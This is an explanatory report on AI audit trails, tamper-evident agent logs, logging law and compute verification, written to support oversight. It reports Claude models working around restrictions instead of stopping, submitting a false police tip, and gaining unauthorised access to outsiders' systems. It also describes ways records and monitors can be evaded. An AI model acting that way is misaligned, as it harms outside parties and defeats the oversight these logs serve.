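A proof for every response is too expensive for most services, so an investigator will usually depend on the organisation's own records of how it set up the system. In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues proposed an audit trail that covers a language model from the collection of its training data to monitoring and incident response after its release. In one of their imagined cases, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank needs to know which model, prompts and settings were live that day and who had approved them. At many organisations, this information is scattered across test software, configuration files and emails.

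The trail records technical events and human decisions together:

| Stage | Technical events | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data sources, filtering, settings, test results | Approval to start training and to release |
| Choosing a base model | Name, version, source, licence | Who owns the project and who authorised it |
| Adapting and testing | Data versions, settings, what the tests covered | Who judged the system ready, and on what conditions |
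| Deployment | Model version, prompts, tools, filters | Approval to go live, and for which users |
| Operation | Usage, regular checks, incidents, updates | What the organisation did about each incident, and why |

The framework divides decisions into approvals, waivers and attestations. An approval allows something, such as a release. A waiver permits an exception to a rule, usually for a limited time or purpose. An attestation here is a formal statement made by a person rather than a chip, for example that the tests were complete. Each entry names the person responsible and gives a reason.

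The architecture has three layers. The first captures events as they happen through small add-ons to existing software, and includes a command-line tool for managers to enter their decisions. The second stores the events in a hash chain, with identifiers that connect a deployment to the model and data behind it. Auditors use the third to check the chain and reconstruct a timeline. A regulator or industry could add its own rules, such as requiring an approval before any deployment.

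If several companies are involved in an AI system, they don't need to share all their records. A model's supplier could give a bank a signed reference to an entry in the supplier's audit trail, along with a few non-sensitive details. The bank's auditors could then check that the entry exists without seeing the supplier's data.

Ojewale and colleagues published a small Python library to show that the idea works. They describe its burden as modest but give no measurements. They say replaying the hash chain confirms that nobody has altered the trail or cut it short. That claim is too strong for a plain chain that only its owner holds. Their design allows for anchoring the trail outside the organisation, but the library only stores it in a file with a hash chain.

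They acknowledge other limits. A trail shows the order of events but not what caused them. A busy system can produce millions of records, far more than people can read. Most real systems combine several models and other components, and somebody has to match up their records. Developers would also keep the evidence about themselves, which raises the question of who gets to see it.

### What agent-logging systems have measured

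AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Investigators need a record of the whole sequence of actions, because a harmful result may come from many steps that each looked reasonable.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that logs eight things about each action, including what the model proposed, which safety rules the software checked, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning because it varies between models and some providers may forbid customers to log it. It puts the events in a hash chain, groups them into Merkle trees, and anchors the trees' roots in a public blockchain.

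They tested each layer by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the very end:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | Found 90% | Found 100% | Found 100% |
| Deleting an event | Found 90% | Found 100% | Found 100% |
| Reordering events | Found 100% | Found 100% | Found 100% |
| Presenting a second version of the log | Found 0% | Found 0% | Found 100% |

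The chain detected edits and deletions everywhere except at the last event, which has no later entry to check it against. The test detected a second version of the log, which is similar to a split view, only by comparing both versions with the anchored roots.

Recording an event took about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate from measurements on a test network that anchoring 100,000 events in groups of 100 would cost $2.30 on a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Larger groups reduce the cost but leave recent events unprotected for longer. With one event per second and 100 events per group, an intruder could rewrite up to 100 seconds of unanchored history.

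Most of these results come from artificial workloads. The real data was 38 events from five programming tasks, which the team used only to check the recording overhead. They say the recorder doesn't guarantee a complete record.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a simpler tool that took 22 microseconds per event. The tool detected all 2,000 random alterations in its tests, but this result applies only when the tamperer doesn't recompute the hashes. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could rebuild the entire chain, and leaves outside anchoring to future work.

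*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an experimental system, also by one author, that is meant to make an agent's run repeatable as well as tamper-evident. The system packages the whole run with a signature, an RFC 3161 timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. An investigator can replay the run using the model's recorded answers, even if the model has since changed.

In ten scenarios, NovaFabric recorded every model call and every expected call to one standard type of tool, but its records were only about 65% complete when measured against all the kinds of evidence each scenario should have produced. The replays never contacted a live model, but only two of the ten runs that used tools finished, because NovaFabric didn't yet substitute the tools' recorded responses. In a larger test on 314 machines, it lost no records, but it could accept only 62 uploads a second, and the slowest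 1% of uploads took at least 27 seconds.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili requires that recording in NovaFabric never delay the agent. If local storage fills up, the system drops or summarises events, so the record could be least complete when the agent is busiest. NovaFabric also relies on the honesty of whoever holds the signing key, who can sign a false record that will pass every later check.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, August 2026) examines making a system wait until the record of an action is safe. Software often treats an entry as saved when it has reached the computer's memory but not the disk. If the machine crashes before the entry reaches the disk, the record is lost even though the action happened. Beshane's prototype gives the caller a signed receipt showing whether the entry had been saved to disk.

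Saving to disk raised the median time about 113-fold, from 142 microseconds to 16 milliseconds, and cut the rate from about 27,200 entries a second to 242. Sixteen milliseconds is still short compared with most AI models' response times, but a large service would soon exceed 242 requests a second on one machine. The prototype checks requests against a simple rule and doesn't run a model. Beshane rebuilt the system because an earlier paper on the same project reported performance that its released software couldn't reproduce.

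| Source | Maturity | Time to record one event | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Research prototype | 48 microseconds | Actions that bypass the recorder |
| Nakrani | Single-author prototype | 22 microseconds | The owner can rebuild the chain |
| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | Single-author, experimental | No comparable figure | Some kinds of event, and drops under load |
| Beshane | Single-author prototype | 142 microseconds in memory, 16 milliseconds on disk | A dishonest signer can show two histories |

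The times were measured on different machines with different workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Even so, hashing appears to be fast enough for almost any agent, and the slow part appears to be making sure a record survives a crash.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as many used in hiring and credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article specifies in detail what the logs must include only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result.

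Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. In a dispute like the Norway one, which begins a year after the test, the logs could already have been deleted. The duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they might not cover a safety test of a general-purpose model.

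None of the three articles requires tamper evidence or a timestamp from an outside party. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection. A draft international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is meant to add technical detail.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The current consolidated text shows which date applies.

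American state laws focus on publishing plans and reporting incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, and developers must publish a report when they release a new model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law doesn't prescribe how developers keep logs.

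New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Hochul signed the bill after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the final duties may differ from those in the June version.

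### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

Agents' logs can contain names, messages and medical details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, but a tamper-evident log is designed to make any removal detectable.

The usual answer is to keep personal data out of the permanent part of the log. Ojewale and colleagues advise logging details about an event instead of its full text. The systems by Beshane, Nakrani, and Bindschaedler and colleagues can store a hash in the log and keep the content elsewhere, where its owner can delete it. But Beshane warns that a hash doesn't hide data that is easy to guess, such as a phone number.

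Another method is to encrypt the content and destroy the key when somebody asks for erasure. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, a master secret produces a key for each group of events, and each group key produces a key for each event in the group. This lets the operator show an auditor three events out of a thousand without exposing the others. It also makes erasure harder, because the operator can recreate a deleted event key from the group key. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the operator must therefore destroy or replace the group key material. The same reasoning applies to the master secret, which can recreate the group keys. The paper doesn't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. Whether it does may depend on the country and on what the remaining details reveal.

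NovaFabric removes sensitive content and signs a statement that it has done so. In tests, it removed all 14 types of planted passwords and other credentials and left nine harmless lookalikes alone. That result came after repairs, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili withdrew an earlier measurement because of a fault in the test data. Credentials tend to follow recognisable patterns, so the result is little evidence that NovaFabric can find a mention of a person's illness in a conversation.

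All of these methods lose some evidence. After an erasure, a regulator can confirm that an entry existed at a given time, but may never learn what it contained. A developer could also use a genuine privacy request as an excuse to destroy an embarrassing record.

### Keeping records and reading them

A log can be complete, permanent and accurately dated even if no one has read it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

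The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal. But Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic could still describe in October what the model had done in July, so some record had evidently survived. Stronger hashes or timestamps would have made that record more convincing to an outsider, but they would not have led anyone to notice it sooner.

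Better-organised records can make the search easier. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' artificial scenarios, a text search of a plain log for one safety check returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant. A search of their structured log returned only the relevant entry. But the researchers knew what they were looking for. A company reviewing its evaluations may not expect a model to contact the police, and so may not search for it. For large systems, Ojewale and colleagues call for tools that flag unusual events automatically.

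A false tip would probably not count as a critical safety incident under California's law. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident that does count starts only when the developer discovers it, so a developer that doesn't read its logs can go months without having to report it.

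## Events that never enter the record

Suppose the developer in the Norway dispute ran its safety test ten times, the model failed nine times, and the developer logged only the pass. The log would be identical if the developer had run the test once and the model had passed. Every signature, timestamp and Merkle proof is calculated from what the log contains, so every check gives the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, the regulator needs evidence that differs between them, such as how long the chips ran or what the staff remember.

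A deleted entry is much easier to detect than one that was never logged. If the developer had logged all ten tests on 3 March and removed nine in June, anyone holding a root from March could ask for a consistency proof, and the log's keeper could not produce one. But if nine tests never entered the log, no root ever covered them, so the later log is still consistent with every earlier root.

### What the VAP draft means by "provably complete"

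Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, proposes "tamper-evident and provably complete audit trails" for the decisions of deployed AI systems. The framework combines existing standards for logs, attestation and signatures. "Complete" here means that auditors can prove they have received all the records, not just a selection, and can detect gaps in the sequence. To do this, they use inclusion proofs, consistency proofs, sequential identifiers and roots anchored outside the operator's control.

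These tools show that nobody has removed a record from the log. Kamimura also lists operators who omit unfavourable records among the threats that VAP addresses, but VAP addresses this threat only when the operator logs a record and later omits it. Kamimura notes that the auditor of an ordinary log cannot tell a period without events from one whose entries somebody deleted. VAP would rule out deletion, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether anything had happened that nobody logged.

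VAP is an individual Internet-Draft that the IETF has not endorsed. Kamimura posted the first version in January 2026. The July version made no technical changes and expires on 22 January 2027. The draft defines no protocol, and its stated purpose is to start a discussion about whether such a framework is needed. It lists tamper-evident storage as a requirement of Article 12 of the EU AI Act, but the article doesn't mention such storage.

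### Sequence numbers, regular entries and receipts

If a recorder numbers every test and the log shows tests 501, 502 and 504, the regulator can ask what happened to 503. Numbering helps catch an employee who drops a bad result, or software that loses records when it is busy. It works only if something outside the developer's control assigns the number before anybody knows the result. Otherwise, the developer can number only the tests it wants to keep. The regulator also has to learn the latest number from another source, because removing the last few entries leaves no gap.

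The numbers must also be consecutive. Kamimura suggests either sequence numbers or UUID v7, a type of identifier that begins with a timestamp. UUID v7 identifiers sort records by time but aren't consecutive, so a missing one leaves no visible gap.

A recorder can also add a "still running" entry at fixed intervals, even when nothing has happened, so a longer gap shows that the recorder stopped. This method assumes that the recorder captures all the work on its machine. The developer could still run the test on another machine. A crash also looks the same in the record as a deliberate shutdown.

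A regulator can also ask the other party to a transaction for its records. Craig Wright could edit his own hard drive but not Overleaf's records of his activity on the site. If the developer rented its chips, the cloud provider's bills might show ten test sessions where the developer's log shows one. To hide the other nine, the developer would need the provider's help. Such records are useful only if the other party kept them and is honest, and the regulator knows who that party is.

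Receipts work better for deployed systems than for internal tests. A customer can keep a model's answer, and the Philadelphia police received their own copy of Claude's false tip. When a developer tests its own model on its own machines, no other party is involved who could keep a copy.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Unrecorded work still uses computing time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, describes how governments could use this to check each other's compliance with AI rules. A company or government would declare which chips it has and what it used them for, and a verifier would check whether the declared work accounts for nearly all of the chips' time.

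Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, which supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. The developer declares 5.6 million for training, 0.9 million for testing and serving customers, and 0.4 million for repairs and idle time. That leaves 0.3 million unexplained, or about 4%. In Shavit's example, 314 H100 chips took a year to perform 10²⁵ calculations. If the developer's chips are equally fast, the unexplained hours would be enough for about a tenth of that run.

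The developer could hide the difference by claiming that its training took 5.9 million hours. The verifier therefore has to know how quickly the declared work could have run. Baker and colleagues list three warning signs: declared jobs that seem unnecessarily slow, chips that use more power than those jobs need, and physical measurements that don't fit the declared work.

The method also assumes that the verifier knows about all the chips, which requires something like a chip registry and inspectors who can recognise dummy servers. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Chips already in use would be harder to track.

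Computing time is a poor way to detect missing safety tests, because the tests use so little of it. At the speed that Schnabl and colleagues measured for a small model on an ordinary GPU, nine tests of a million tokens each would take about 12 chip-hours. A 1% error in the developer's accounts would be 72,000 chip-hours. Larger models need more time per test, but the regulator would still be unlikely to find the nine failures this way. Baker and colleagues limit their study to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months.

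### Observing the machines independently

A verifier can check declared work against its own measurements. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between parts of a computer cluster, and the verifier looks for traffic that the declared work doesn't explain. This can reveal some undeclared work on known machines, but only if the traffic is unencrypted or the verifier has the key.

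A tap's position also affects what it captures. Capturing all traffic between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects them. Taps farther from the chips capture less, and a test that runs on one chip might send almost no data past them.

Sensors can measure a chip's power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Installers could add them to existing chips, even ones with poor security. But the verifier has to infer what a chip is doing from the outside, so the results are imprecise. Baker and colleagues consider sensors most suitable when it matters little if a small fraction of the computing goes undeclared. Precise accounting might need one sensor per chip, or millions in total. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

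Owners may also fear that a tap or sensor is secretly spying on them. The paper's suggested safeguards include simple open-source designs that both sides have vetted, physical scans of the finished devices, and strict limits on what the devices can transmit.

A more direct solution would be a chip that cannot work without making a record. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for every job, and the owner could not delete a certificate or avoid creating one. In principle, this could reveal even a short safety test, if it ran on such a chip.

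It also assumes that the owner can't break the chip's protection, which is doubtful. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the relevant security technologies from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws in chips they have already made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

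### Inspections and whistleblowers

Inspections can find some undeclared machines, but inspectors have to know which buildings to visit. Satellite images may suggest where to look, and checks during construction can reveal hidden rooms, as they do at nuclear sites. Baker and colleagues treat searches for hidden data centres as a supplement to other methods, because an owner could build underground or spread the chips over many small sites.

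People may know about events that no log recorded. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially see some of their employer's claims. In the Norway dispute, an engineer who had watched the model fail nine times would recognise that a declaration of a single test was false. Regular in-person meetings with the verifier would make it harder for an employer to silence staff. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could encourage staff to come forward.

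Whistleblowing depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini names 1,254, so a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. But a single employee may be able to rerun a safety test. As AI takes over more engineering work, large projects will also need fewer people, so fewer could report a violation.

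### RAND's six layers

Baker and colleagues organise these methods into six layers, drawing on published research and interviews with 18 experts. They describe readiness in words and give no dates.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Jobs that the owner would rather not record | Some versions are common, but they are unlikely to resist a determined owner |
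| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Technical problems remain, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Computing that the declared work doesn't explain | Technical problems remain, and somebody has to make and install the sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know and choose to report | Ready to use, with unclear effectiveness |
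| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Simple and well established, with unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | What agencies can find without cooperation | Already in use, with unclear effectiveness, and hard for third parties to check |

A complete layer has to establish that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that known chips did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden clusters. A cheat will target the weakest check, so the system's overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that this check catches it.

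The three technical layers seem less independent than the paper suggests. It calls its layers largely independent and says a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself, but chips already in use are a problem for all three. Older chips may lack the necessary security features, and nobody can attach a tap or sensor to a chip they can't find.

Much of the technology still has to be developed. The open problems include:

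- identifying the code, weights and data on a chip when its owner has disguised them;
- confirming from network traffic that a cluster did only the declared work;
- detecting code and data designed to fool a verifier who repeats part of a job;
- predicting how much time and power a job should need;
- building tamper-proof server enclosures, and small computer clusters that both sides trust.

Baker and colleagues found that most of these problems were getting little or no attention in early 2025. They expect owners to be able to evade the technical layers until there is substantial progress. The 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues addresses part of the network-traffic problem.

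### Evidence that only the auditor can see

Outsiders may not be able to see even a complete record. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) omits some of the evidence in the internal one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

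A member of the public could therefore have read an accurate document and formed too favourable a view. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic did neither, and that they changed none of their conclusions when it read the review before publication.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report on this subject. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that the overall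 effect plausibly did exceed 2.

METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted its November review and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carries a similar statement. Such a statement, like a gap in a series of numbers, reveals that something is missing but doesn't let readers examine it.

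Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company keeps some information confidential because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Anthropic has therefore begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra objects that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on "opaque judgment". She adds that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Giving auditors access is better than relying on the developer's word alone, but the public then has to trust the auditor's judgement.

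Preparing records for an auditor can also reveal that an earlier search missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and announced them in July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed. That set contained the fourth incident, which had occurred in January.

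Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incident of similar or greater severity. This search could cover only sessions whose transcripts Anthropic had kept.
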